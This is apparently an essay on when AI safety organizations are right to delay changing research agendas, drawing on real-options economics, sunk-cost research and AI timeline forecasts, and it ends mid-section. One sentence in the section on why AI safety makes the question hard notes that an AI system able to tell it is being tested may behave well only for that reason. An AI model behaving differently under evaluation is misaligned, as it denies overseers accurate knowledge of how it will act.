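# Rational Waiting and Organizational Inertia in AI Safety Strategy

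## Two explanations for the same inaction

AI safety organizations are the nonprofits, university groups and company teams that try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Most of them bet their people and reputation on a research agenda, a set of questions and methods. The evidence for an agenda can change quickly as new AI systems appear and old techniques succeed or fail on them, yet the organization may carry on as before. An economist might call this patience, because changing course is expensive and next year's evidence may be better. A psychologist might attribute it to the money already spent, habit, or the staff's attachment to their work. The two cases look alike from the outside, and people inside can defend either one by appealing to option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

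Both explanations appeared in a short exchange in May 2022, after Nathan Barnard posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asking when AI safety research does harm. Barnard worried that safety work makes AI systems more useful as well as safer. Nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby, so research that fixes the robot also brings its successors closer to market. If the hard problems appear only in much more capable systems, a moderate amount of safety research might persuade a company to deploy a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. The net effect then depends on how hard the safety problem is, whether safety comes in degrees or is all or nothing, and whether companies would have done the same work anyway. Barnard did not claim to know the net effect, but concluded that option value favors continuing the research because a research program is much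 easier to stop than to start.

A commenter thought the opposite was often true, writing that once people earn their living from an activity, it can be very hard to stop, especially if impartial outsiders lack the expertise to evaluate it easily. The person who replied conceded that this was very reasonable.

The two explanations disagree about whether a program is easy to stop. If it is easy to stop but hard to restart, continuing keeps both choices open, while stopping is difficult to undo. If it is hard to stop, each further year of salaries and hiring makes it harder, and continuing uses up the flexibility that was supposed to justify it. Option value would then be a reason against starting the program, or for ending it early. Both premises are partly true, because a research team is difficult to dismiss and, once scattered, difficult to reassemble.

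Barnard's argument has another weakness, which the commenter did not address. Waiting is valuable only if it brings information that could change the decision. Barnard had such information in mind, and called for someone to model the value of safety research and estimate the quantities involved, guessing that the result would favor one style of research over another. But if nobody does the modeling, the same appeal to option value will be just as persuasive in five years.

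A *rational wait* is a delay whose expected gain from new information exceeds the expected loss from delaying. A *rationalized wait* is a delay defended afterwards with reasons that did not cause it. A delay can be both, because the first definition concerns its merits and the second concerns its history. For example, a director may put off a decision for six months because they cannot face telling the staff that their project is over. If a sufficiently useful result is due in that time, the delay is the right choice despite the poor motive.

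Probably more often, both explanations apply: an organization has good reasons to wait for a while, and then waits longer. It is more useful to ask how much of the delay those reasons justify than whether the organization is "really" rational or "really" stuck. Later sections discuss when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks and how an outsider might test for this, but the terms need to be defined first.

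### The basic terms

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit has spent three years and $4 million developing a method for reading the internal workings of AI models. New results suggest that its staff would do more good by building monitors, software that watches what AI systems do and raises an alarm. The nonprofit keeps working on its old method for another eighteen months.

*Option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, compared with settling it now. Suppose another group will finish a large, decisive test of the nonprofit's method in six months. By waiting for the result, the nonprofit avoids the risk of abandoning a method that works. *Option value*, a wiki entry last edited by Caleb Maresca in 2023, defines the term more briefly as "the value of being able to delay a decision" and cautions that writers often use it without defining it. Economists use the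 term for three distinct quantities, one of which can be positive even when acting at once is the better choice. A director who tells a funder that waiting "has option value" may therefore be right without having shown that the nonprofit should wait.

The $4 million is a *sunk cost*, a past cost that no available choice can recover. It is gone if the nonprofit stays and gone if it leaves, so the sum itself is no reason to do either. (What the money bought, such as a skilled team, may well be a reason, and that is a separate matter.)

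A *switching cost* is a future cost of changing course, such as retraining, lost output or the price of changing back. If the nonprofit's researchers would need four months to learn to build monitors, and would publish little in the meantime, the nonprofit should count those months when deciding whether to switch. People easily confuse the two kinds of cost because "we have put so much into this" can refer to either.

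*Status quo bias* means preferring an option because it is the current one, beyond what its merits and the difficulty of switching justify. The director might recommend monitors without hesitation to a new organization with the same staff and budget, and the advantage of monitors might be large enough to justify the four months of retraining. If the director still prefers the old method for their own organization, and can point to no information worth waiting for, the most likely explanation is that the old method is already in place.

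*Escalation of commitment* is continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after new evidence counts against it. For example, a nonprofit might hire three more people to rescue a method that did badly in a large test. Escalation isn't necessarily a mistake, since the fault may be small enough for three people to fix.

*Organizational inertia* is resistance to change that comes from an organization's structure, incentives and routines. For example, the nonprofit's main grant may name the method, and its researchers may be promoted for publishing papers about it. Such arrangements can keep an organization from changing even when everyone in it would privately prefer to change, so inertia needs a different remedy from a bias in the director's judgment.

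Of the eighteen months, the nonprofit spent six waiting for the test, and it was right to wait. Suppose it then needed four more to finish a contract, because the penalty for leaving early would have outweighed the benefit of moving sooner. The remaining eight months are the *excess delay*, the part of a delay that neither option value nor switching costs can explain. This excess delay may have begun without anyone at the nonprofit noticing, because the director had a good argument for the first six months and could have kept using it.

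### Why AI safety makes the question hard

A safety research agenda rarely produces evidence as clear as the quarterly losses of a failing factory. Researchers often intend its results for AI systems more capable than any that exist, and a technique that works on present systems may fail on later ones. Good behavior in a test is also ambiguous, since an AI system that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. An agenda can run for years without a result that clearly supports or undermines it. Because evidence arrives slowly, long waits are more defensible, but organizations that are waiting for no good reason can also use the delay as an excuse. The commenter's remark about impartial outsiders is quite relevant here, because the people best able to judge a specialized agenda are frequently employed to work on it.

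The length of a sensible wait also depends on *timelines*, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A research plan that needs ten years is reasonable if dangerous systems are twenty years away and close to useless if they are two years away. Timelines can lengthen or shorten within months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during that year. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) pointed to later dates. It found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's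 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

Less than three months later the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update concerns a milestone they call the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's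 best human team working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.

An organization might have decided in August to keep its agenda until a test result due at the end of 2027. In the shortest of the August forecasts, the even-odds date for the milestone was about a year after the result was due, and in the others it was later still. Under the November forecasts, the milestone will probably have passed before the result is in. Waiting was defensible in August but is now doubtful, even though the organization has done nothing differently.

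The November dates are uncertain too. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They acknowledged that the modeling might contain errors, and they reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had been inaccurate. METR's estimate influenced the revision more than anything else, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The revision is still the group's latest, and others have changed their views in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions written eight days later, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year, but also found many skeptics.

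A director can draw opposite lessons from these shifting forecasts. If a forecast can move by a year or so between one summer and the following autumn, an organization that rebuilt its agenda after every revision would repeatedly disrupt its work and finish very little. That is a reasonable argument for waiting. But another update is always a few months away, so an organization that never intended to change could make the same argument each time.

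Delay in this field also has a drawback that the owner of a postponed factory may not face. A factory that opens two years late can make the same goods, but safety knowledge protects only against dangers that come after it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this in an economic model. An AI company divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. The safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the later chance of catastrophe. Under the model's baseline assumptions, extra safety research should come early if it uses computing power taken from customer services. If full-speed development would have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this early research lowers the chance to 51 percent, and if the chance would have been 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.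 These results come from a calibrated model and compare early safety research with full-speed development, not with the same research done later, so they don't show how much harm a month of delay would do.

Gan also found little benefit in waiting to learn what the safety technology will be like before committing computing power. This result holds among the simple rules Gan tested, which give safety research a constant share. The exception is safety work that also makes AI more capable, which Barnard worried about in 2022. But Gan's model concerns how much computing power safety research as a whole should get. A single team choosing between two agendas may have much more to learn by waiting.

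## Option value: when waiting is worth its cost

A team choosing between two research agendas is in much the same position as a company deciding whether to build a factory. Each can commit now or wait to see how things turn out. Economists have studied the company's decision for about fifty years, and their results are probably the strongest defense for an organization that seems slow to change.

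Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, pointed out that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above the long-run cost of making it, and that firms already in business carry on through long periods of losses. The simplest textbook theory predicts that a firm will invest once the price covers that long-run cost and shut down once the price no longer covers its running costs. Dixit's explanation was that time brings information about a project's prospects, which a firm can no longer use once it has committed. A good deal of inertia is therefore optimal. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) was the first detailed account of the theory behind this explanation.

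The central idea is the *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later action such as starting, expanding or ending a project. The name comes from finance, where a stock option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. A holder who uses the option early gives up the chance to see where the share price goes. A firm that could build a factory has a similar option, which it uses up by building.

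### A profitable factory that should wait

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, and the firm can't get its $800 back once it has built the factory.

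If the firm builds today for $800, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300, so under the textbook rule it should go ahead. If it instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of getting a factory worth $1,650 for $800, and otherwise it spends nothing. That plan is worth $386 today, which is $86 more than building now.

The $86 is the value of avoiding a bad investment minus the cost of delay. By waiting, the firm misses the first year's $100 sale but earns another year's interest on its $800, so the delay costs a little over $27 in today's money. In return, the firm avoids paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. That $250 loss has a 50% chance of happening and would come a year from now, so avoiding it is worth just under $114 today.

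Ten years earlier, Ben Bernanke had turned this reasoning into a rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). Under his rule, an investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

Under that rule, possible good news does not add to the value of waiting. If the high price in Pindyck's example were $200 instead of $150, the factory would be a far better investment, but the advantage of waiting would still be $86, because the firm would build after a rise to either price. Only news that would make the firm regret building gives it a reason to wait. A research director who wants to wait because next year's results "could be very exciting" has not yet given a reason to do so. The director needs to name a possible result that would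 make moving now a mistake.

### What a rational wait requires

Waiting is rational only if the organization is uncertain which choice is better, information that could change the choice is on its way, the action is hard to reverse, and the delay would do less harm than the information is worth. If any of these conditions is missing, the organization should decide now.

Waiting is worth its cost only when uncertainty is substantial. Pindyck's firm should wait if a price rise and a price fall are equally likely, but it should build at once if the chance of a rise is above 88 percent. Building would still turn out to be a mistake in up to 12 percent of cases, but that risk is too small to justify the delay.

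When people appeal to option value, the requirement they most often forget is probably that new information must be on its way. Great uncertainty about the future is not enough to justify keeping one's options open because, as Bernanke noted, uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision. If the widget firm will know no more next year than it does today, waiting leaves it with the same choice and loses it a year's sales.

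Waiting reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished two kinds. A firm learns how much time and effort a difficult project will take only by doing the work, whereas the prices of labor and materials change whether or not the firm does anything. Safety teams face both kinds. Timelines will become clearer whatever a particular team does, so a team can wait to learn about them. But a team that doubts whether it could build a good monitor has to try building one to find out, which is a reason to start early on a small scale.

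The information must also be strong enough to change the team's mind. Bernanke illustrated this by representing an investor's belief as the share of white marbles in an urn. The investor adds a white marble after each piece of good news and a black one after each piece of bad news. One more marble changes the share noticeably when the urn holds ten, but hardly at all when it holds a thousand. Researchers who have defended an agenda for ten years have often built up so much confidence that one new result would barely change their views. They may be right to be so confident, but then they can't justify a delay by saying they are waiting for next spring's result.

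The firm has no reason to wait if it can reverse its investment at no cost. If it could sell its factory for the full $800, it would build today, collect the first $100, and sell if the price fell. Even when the investment can't be reversed, a short delay can cost more than it saves if the potential mistake is small. Pindyck calculated that a firm able to build the same factory for less than $642 should do so at once. It might still regret the purchase, but by less than $92, and the sale it would lose by waiting outweighs that risk.

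### When to end a project

Most AI safety organizations already have a project and need to know when to stop it. In *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2012) analyzed this choice with a three-period model and used it to judge farmers' decisions in an experiment. The model gives an exact *exit trigger*, the level of performance or evidence at which ending or replacing a project becomes the better choice.

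A project pays its owner X this year. Next year the payment rises by h with probability p, or otherwise falls by h. The year after, it rises or falls by h again. The owner can end the project in any year and collect a salvage value L on top of that year's payment, but can never restart it. If it is still running in the final year, it ends then and the owner collects L. The interest rate is r, and q = 1 + r.

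Suppose the project pays 10 this year, the step is 5 with even odds, the salvage value is 110 and the interest rate is 10 percent. An owner who stops today gets 10 + 110 = 120. An owner who commits to running the project to the end expects 10 this year, 10 next year and 120 the year after. Discounted to today, that is 10 + 10/1.1 + 120/1.21, or about 118.3. Stopping looks better because the salvage money would earn 11 a year in the bank, while the project is expected to earn only 10.

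This comparison, the standard net present value rule, gives the following trigger:

simple exit trigger = rL − h(2p − 1)[1 + 1/(1 + q)]

At even odds, 2p − 1 is zero, so the subtracted term is also zero and the trigger is rL, which is 11. Under this rule, the owner should stop whenever the project pays less than 11.

Instead of choosing now between stopping today and running to the end, the owner can carry on for one year and decide again. If the payment rises to 15, it beats the 11 from the bank and they continue. If it falls to 5, they stop. The good branch is worth 15/1.1 + 125/1.21, or 116.9, and the bad branch is worth 115/1.1, or 104.5. The average is 110.7, and adding this year's 10 gives 120.7, compared with 120 from stopping today. The owner should therefore keep the project even though it earns less than the bank would pay.

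To find the new trigger, set the value of stopping now equal to the value of carrying on with the right to stop next year. This year's payment drops out because the owner receives it either way, which leaves

L = [X + h(2p − 1) + (1 − p)L]/q + p[X + 2ph + L]/q²

The first fraction is next year's expected payment, plus the salvage value in case the payment falls and the owner stops. The second is the final year's payment and salvage value, which the owner reaches only if the payment rose first. Multiply both sides by q² and collect terms. The salvage terms come to L(q − 1)(q + p) and the terms in X to X(q + p). Dividing by q + p, and remembering that q − 1 is r, gives

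option exit trigger = rL − h[2p − q/(p + q)]

With the example's numbers, this threshold is 11 − 5 × 0.3125, or about 9.4. A project paying between 9.4 and 11 is disappointing, but the owner should keep it for now. Below 9.4, option value no longer justifies continuing, and the owner should stop.

The two triggers differ only because stopping is final. If the owner could buy the project back next year for the 110 they sold it for, they would lose only a year's expected payment of 10 by stopping, and they would earn 11 in interest. The trigger would therefore be 11 again.

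Bigger steps widen the gap. With a step of 2, the trigger is 10.4, so the owner of a project paying 10 should stop. With a step of 10, the trigger is 7.9, so the owner should continue. Musshoff and colleagues warn against concluding that volatile projects should run for longer. A more volatile project has a lower trigger but is also more likely to fall a long way quickly, so it may reach its trigger sooner or later than a steady one. An organization that works in a turbulent field should therefore tolerate worse results before it quits, but should not necessarily take longer to quit.

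Impatience, by contrast, favors stopping sooner. At an interest rate of 12 percent, the trigger rises to 11.7, so the project paying 10 should end at once. Musshoff and colleagues also represent risk aversion as a higher interest rate, so in their model cautious owners should give up earlier. This contradicts the usual idea that staying put is cautious.

Research may not fit this pattern. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm whose research has unpredictable results and found that its trigger for abandoning the work can lie above the simple break-even point, so the firm should sometimes drop a project that still has a positive expected profit. Option value therefore does not always favor persistence, even in theory, and a safety organization can't assume that its own exit trigger lies below the break-even point.

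### A team choosing between two agendas

Safety research has no cash flow, but the same method works with any measure of benefit. For example, a team might work on agenda A, a slow theoretical program that should be useful if powerful AI is a long way off. Agenda B would produce monitoring tools that are useful soon. The team puts the chance of short timelines at 0.6. Compared with staying on A, moving to B gains 100 units of benefit if timelines are short and loses 80 if they are long. Either way, the move also loses 10 units, mostly to retraining.

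If the team moves now and can never move back, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 18. This is clearly better than staying on A forever, and a director could reasonably recommend the move on that basis alone.

But in six months the team will see a result that bears on timelines. If it waits until then, the move will have a quarter less effect, so the gain shrinks from 100 to 75 and the loss from 80 to 60. Moving still costs 10. If the result will settle the question, the team will move only if timelines are short, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (75 − 10), or 39, more than twice as much as moving now.

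Results in this field are seldom that clear. Suppose the signal is right 70 percent of the time, whether timelines are short or long. If the team moves when the signal points to short timelines, it moves correctly with probability 0.42 and wrongly with probability 0.12. Waiting is then worth 0.42 × 75 − 0.12 × 60 − 0.54 × 10, or 18.9, which is barely better than moving at once. With a signal that is right 60 percent of the time, waiting does much worse.

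| What the team learns in six months | Value of waiting | Part that comes from learning | Compared with moving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 39 | 28 | +21 |
| A signal that is 70% accurate | 18.9 | 7.9 | +0.9 |
| A signal that is 60% accurate | 12.2 | 1.2 | −5.8 |
| Nothing, and the team then moves | 11 | 0 | −7 |

The bottom row shows the loss from delay. A team that waits six months, learns nothing and moves anyway ends up with 11 instead of 18, a loss of 7. Waiting is justified only if the information is worth more than that. The break-even accuracy is about 69 percent.

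With the 60 percent signal, waiting is a mistake, even though it has option value in one sense that economists use. Learning improves the team's later choice by 1.2 units, a gain that environmental economists call quasi-option value, but the team loses 5.8 units by waiting. Whether the team should wait depends on the value of waiting minus the value of acting now.

These calculations do not include past spending. Moving now is worth 18 whether the team has put one million dollars or ten million into agenda A. The exit triggers likewise include the project's salvage value but not its original price. The cost of moving does count, and the example sets it at 10. Economists have tried to measure what it costs scientists to change fields, and a real team should use an estimate of that kind instead.

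The numbers are hard to know, and a safety team that wanted to stay with its current agenda could choose figures that favored staying. The calculation is still useful because the director must commit to claims that colleagues can dispute, which saying "we are keeping our options open" does not require. These claims include how accurate the signal will be and when it will arrive.

### Uncertainty and the cost of turning back

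A team close to even odds on short timelines has the most to learn. If it puts the chance of short timelines at 60 percent, it should wait for a signal that is certain to be correct, but above about 78 percent it should move at once, even though that signal is only six months away. At 90 percent, a signal with 70 percent accuracy should not affect the decision, however interested the team is in the result. If the signal pointed to long timelines, the team would still think short ones nearly 80 percent likely and would move anyway.

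When the value of a project keeps changing, waiting can be worth a great deal. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should hold off until a project's benefits are twice its costs. Pindyck's version of their formula gives a threshold of exactly two when the project's value varies by 20 percent a year and the interest rate and the yearly cost of waiting are both 4 percent. If the value varies by 30 percent, the benefits must reach about 2.8 times the costs. So a director who sees that agenda B is somewhat better than agenda A but stays with A may be doing what the theory recommends.

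All this assumes that the team can't go back. Suppose instead that it can use another 10 units to return to agenda A once the certain signal arrives. If it moves now and timelines turn out to be short, it gains 90. If they turn out to be long, it loses a quarter of the 80, plus 10 on each move, for a total of 40. Moving now is then worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 40, or 38, compared with 39 for waiting. Being able to return removes nearly all the advantage of waiting, and if the return used up less than 7.5 units, moving now would be the better plan.

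This fits a general result. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, showed that a firm is more willing to invest today if it can sell off capacity later, and less willing if it can expand later. For a research team, anything that makes a new agenda easier to leave, such as short contracts or leave of absence from the old one, is therefore also a reason to try it sooner. The option to expand favors starting small, because a team that can move two people now and eight later has less reason to move all ten today.

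Being able to switch back easily is useful only if the signal is good enough to act on. If the 70 percent signal points to long timelines, the team now thinks short timelines are 39 percent likely. If it is still on agenda A, it should stay there, because B would do worse than A over the remaining time even if switching caused no loss. But if it has already moved to B, it should stay on B, because staying has an expected loss of about 7 and switching back has a loss of 10.

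Two teams with the same beliefs, values and evidence should therefore go on doing different things if their current positions differ. Economists call this *hysteresis*, an effect that persists after its cause has gone, and the term appears in the title of Dixit's article. The switching cost fully explains the difference between the teams, so an outsider who accused either of status quo bias would be wrong. But a switching cost justifies staying only while it exceeds the expected loss from staying. If the evidence for long timelines became strong enough that staying on B had an expected loss of 15, the team on B should switch despite a switching cost of 10.

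### Deadlines

So far the delay has reduced the move's effect by a quarter. With the 70 percent signal, the team should wait only if it loses less than about 28 percent of that effect by waiting. If the losses build up evenly over time, there is very little room for further delay. If the result had been due three weeks later, moving now would have been better. A certain signal would justify a much longer wait, up to a loss of 60 percent.

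Even a quarter may be too generous, because it treats short and long timelines alike. If timelines are short, six months may be a large part of the time that remains, and if they are long, it hardly matters. Suppose the wait forfeits half of the gain when timelines are short but only a tenth of the loss when they are long. Waiting for a fully reliable signal is then worth 24, still better than 18, but waiting for the 70 percent signal is worth only 7. Delay does the most harm when the team ought to have moved. This is a serious problem for organizations that are waiting to learn about timelines in particular, because by the time the evidence for short timelines is overwhelming, there may be little time left to use it.

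Pindyck's formula behaves the same way. When the yearly cost of waiting doubles from 4 to 8 percent of the project's value, the benefits needed to justify investing fall from twice the project's cost to about 1.4 times. As the cost of waiting grows without limit, option value shrinks to nothing and the old textbook rule is correct again. If waiting costs nothing, the firm should never invest, however profitable the project becomes, because it can always do at least as well by holding the option longer. An organization that ignores the cost of delay is in effect assuming that waiting costs nothing, so it will always conclude that it should wait, whatever the evidence.

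A fixed deadline makes the decision simpler. If the owner of an expiring patent or mineral lease, to use Pindyck's examples, must act today or never, there is no option left to preserve, and any project worth more than its cost is worth starting. Safety research faces similar deadlines when a grant round closes, a hiring season ends, or a company settles the design of its next system. If agenda B can influence that design only until March, a result due in April can't help the team decide whether to try, however informative it is.

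### Rivals

Competition can create a deadline. In Pindyck's example, the market has room for only one firm, and a firm that waits for better information finds a competitor already there. But in earlier research by Weeds on patent races, both rivals may still wait if the uncertainty is large enough, because the loser at least avoids paying for a failed technology.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do, lacks this protection. In Tan's model, two countries compete, and the first to deploy pays I and takes the entire prize, worth V. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each country loses D in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a country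 leads or follows, so leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose the prize is 50, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent and the loss from a catastrophe is 400. The leader expects to lose 50 and the follower expects to lose 80, so each country would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Waiting normally protects a firm from its own mistakes, but here it does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes. A country that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which grows with the size of the catastrophe.

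The two terms cancel only under the strong assumption that if one country holds back, the other will deploy at that same moment with the same chance of disaster. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so if one country's restraint led the other to slow down too, the follower's chance of catastrophe would be lower than the leader's. The terms would then no longer cancel, and waiting would have value again. The model is therefore best read as describing what happens when neither side believes its restraint will affect the other.

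The race affects safety teams mainly through their deadlines, since they are not competing for a prize of this kind. If developers hurry, agenda B has less time to be useful, and each month of waiting loses more of its value. Other groups that might take up agenda B can have the opposite effect, making waiting more attractive relative to moving now. Suppose another group does much of the valuable work on B, so that the team's gain under short timelines falls from 100 to 60, while its loss from abandoning A if timelines are long stays at 80. The expected value of moving now then falls from 18 to -6, but waiting six months for a conclusive signal is still worth 21.

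## Sunk costs and the legitimate effects of past investment

The comparison between agendas A and B left out what the team had already spent. The standard argument for ignoring such costs has four steps:

1. A choice should depend only on how the consequences of the available options differ.
2. No available option can recover a sunk cost, so the cost is the same whichever option the organization takes.
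3. The sunk cost therefore makes no difference between the options.
4. So it should not affect the choice.

The nonprofit has already spent $4 million on its old method. Suppose that continuing with it would bring benefits worth $2 million, net of further expenses, and that building monitors would bring $3.5 million. Monitors are then better by $1.5 million. Subtracting the $4 million from both options gives −$2 million and −$0.5 million, and the difference is still $1.5 million. It would be the same if the nonprofit had spent $40 million.

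Earlier spending can still matter through its effect on future returns. It may be the reason continuing would bring $2 million rather than half that, and this belongs in the calculation. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody distinguishes this effect from honoring a sunk cost. People *honor* a sunk cost if they choose one option but would have chosen the other had they never incurred the cost, with everything else the same. Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket and still want to go, but would have stayed at home if you had no ticket and had to pay $1,000 at the door. You are not honoring a sunk cost, because having the ticket saves you $1,000. You would be honoring one if you went only because you had paid, and would have stayed at home if you had found the ticket in the street.

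### What past spending leaves behind

An organization may have gained skills, tools, information and a reputation from its past spending, as well as a position in its field that it would have to pay to regain. All of these affect what it can do next.

Skills and tools are worth whatever they add to future work, which may be far more or far less than they cost. Software that took $500,000 to write is worth nothing if it is useful only for a method that has failed. Existing skills and tools are a reason to stay with the old method only if they would be less useful elsewhere. If the nonprofit's engineers would be just as good at building monitors, their skill adds the same value to both options and cancels out, as the $4 million did. A director can easily count skills twice, first in the forecast of what the old method will achieve and again as a separate loss from switching.

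Work already done also reduces the work that remains. A project with a $5 million budget may have been a poor idea from the start, but once $4 million has been spent, the organization can get the finished product for another $1 million. If the product is worth $2 million and nothing better is available, it should finish. People who look at the whole budget can make the mistake of abandoning a project that is worth finishing. Doody describes experiments by Chip Heath on what others have called the reverse sunk cost effect. In a case of this kind, someone buys a house for $200,000 to renovate and resell, and then the market falls. The house would now sell for $160,000 as it is, or for $230,000 after $50,000 of work. Finishing would leave the owner $20,000 better off than selling at once, but the owner may refuse to put more money into a project that can no longer break even.

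Information from earlier work is harder to judge, because a long run of failures can be a reason to continue. Suppose a team is looking for a hidden flaw in an AI system with ten components. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a flaw exists, and that any component is equally likely to contain it. The first search therefore has a 5 percent chance of finding it. After eight searches find nothing, the team should put the chance that a flaw exists at only 17 percent, but the next search has an 8 percent chance of finding it. The team therefore has a better reason to make the ninth search than it had to make the first, even though it is now more pessimistic about the project. A newcomer given the eight results should make the ninth search too, so the effort already spent plays no part in the decision.

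The cost of re-entry matters only if the organization might want to go back. If rebuilding its old team would cost the nonprofit $1.5 million, and there is a 20 percent chance that it will want to, leaving has an expected cost of $300,000. That reduces the advantage of monitors from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. Subtracting the full rebuilding cost would be correct only if a return were certain.

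### What it costs scientists to change direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. The data came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also sets aside money for calls for proposals on particular subjects. Myers used an algorithm to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, and modeled who applied, accounting for how many competitors each scientist expected. When scientists pass up a generous call on an unfamiliar topic, their choice gives some evidence of how much more money they would need to switch.

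Scientists would need much more funding to change subject even slightly. Moving one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post quoting an early version of the paper. In Myers's example, scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need that fourfold increase to work next on a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV instead of a dengue vaccine, also in monkeys. Familiarity with the subject affected applications far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

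Part of this is a switching cost in the strict sense. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and specialized knowledge is hard to replace. But the estimate is based on scientists' choices, so it also reflects their preferences. A virologist who loves viruses will want more money to switch, even to a subject they would be equally good at. An organization that used the fourfold figure as its switching cost would be treating its staff's attachment to their work as an external cost. The NIH also uses these calls partly to fill gaps in its portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists already liked less. Myers also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, and that this may more than offset the additional cost.

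*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals cited in millions of papers with those the same researchers had cited before. It also included a similar analysis of patents. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were about one and a half times as likely as average to be among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, while those furthest away were less than half as likely. The penalty has grown over five decades. Researchers who move may have been doing badly already, but the study also found substantial penalties when outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or pulled people into new areas.

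In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. A further difficulty for safety research is that citations are a poor measure of whether work prevented harm. A competent but unremarkable monitor that a company installs in time may be worth more than a celebrated paper on the old agenda.

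Even so, the penalty is large enough to affect real decisions. In the earlier example, the team gained 100 units by moving to agenda B if timelines were short. If inexperience reduced that gain to 80, moving now would be worth 6 units instead of 18. If it reduced the gain to 70, moving now would be worth nothing, and the team could reasonably stay where it is. But a penalty for switching that will be just as large next year is no reason to postpone a move the team has already decided to make. If the penalty grows as people become more specialized, it is a reason to move sooner.

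### Evidence that people count sunk costs

The best-known experiments are in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, participants imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that the trips were on the same weekend and that neither ticket was refundable. Slightly more than half chose Michigan. In another, participants had to decide whether to spend a company's last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar could not detect, although a rival was already selling a better one. Eighty-five percent said yes when the company had already spent $9 million and the plane was 90 percent complete, compared with 17 percent when it had spent nothing.

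Those choices were imaginary, but Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a university theater. People who came to buy a $15 season ticket randomly received no discount, $2 off or $7 off. Everyone had been willing to buy before learning of any discount, so the groups should have been equally keen on the theater. Those who paid full price went to about four plays in the first half of the season, and the others went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half, which suggests the influence of a past payment fades.

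Evidence from businesses is harder to interpret. A firm that paid a lot for something may keep it because it had good reason to think it valuable, which would also explain the high price. To avoid this problem, Guenzel (*In Too Deep*, 2025) looked for price changes that came after the decision to buy.

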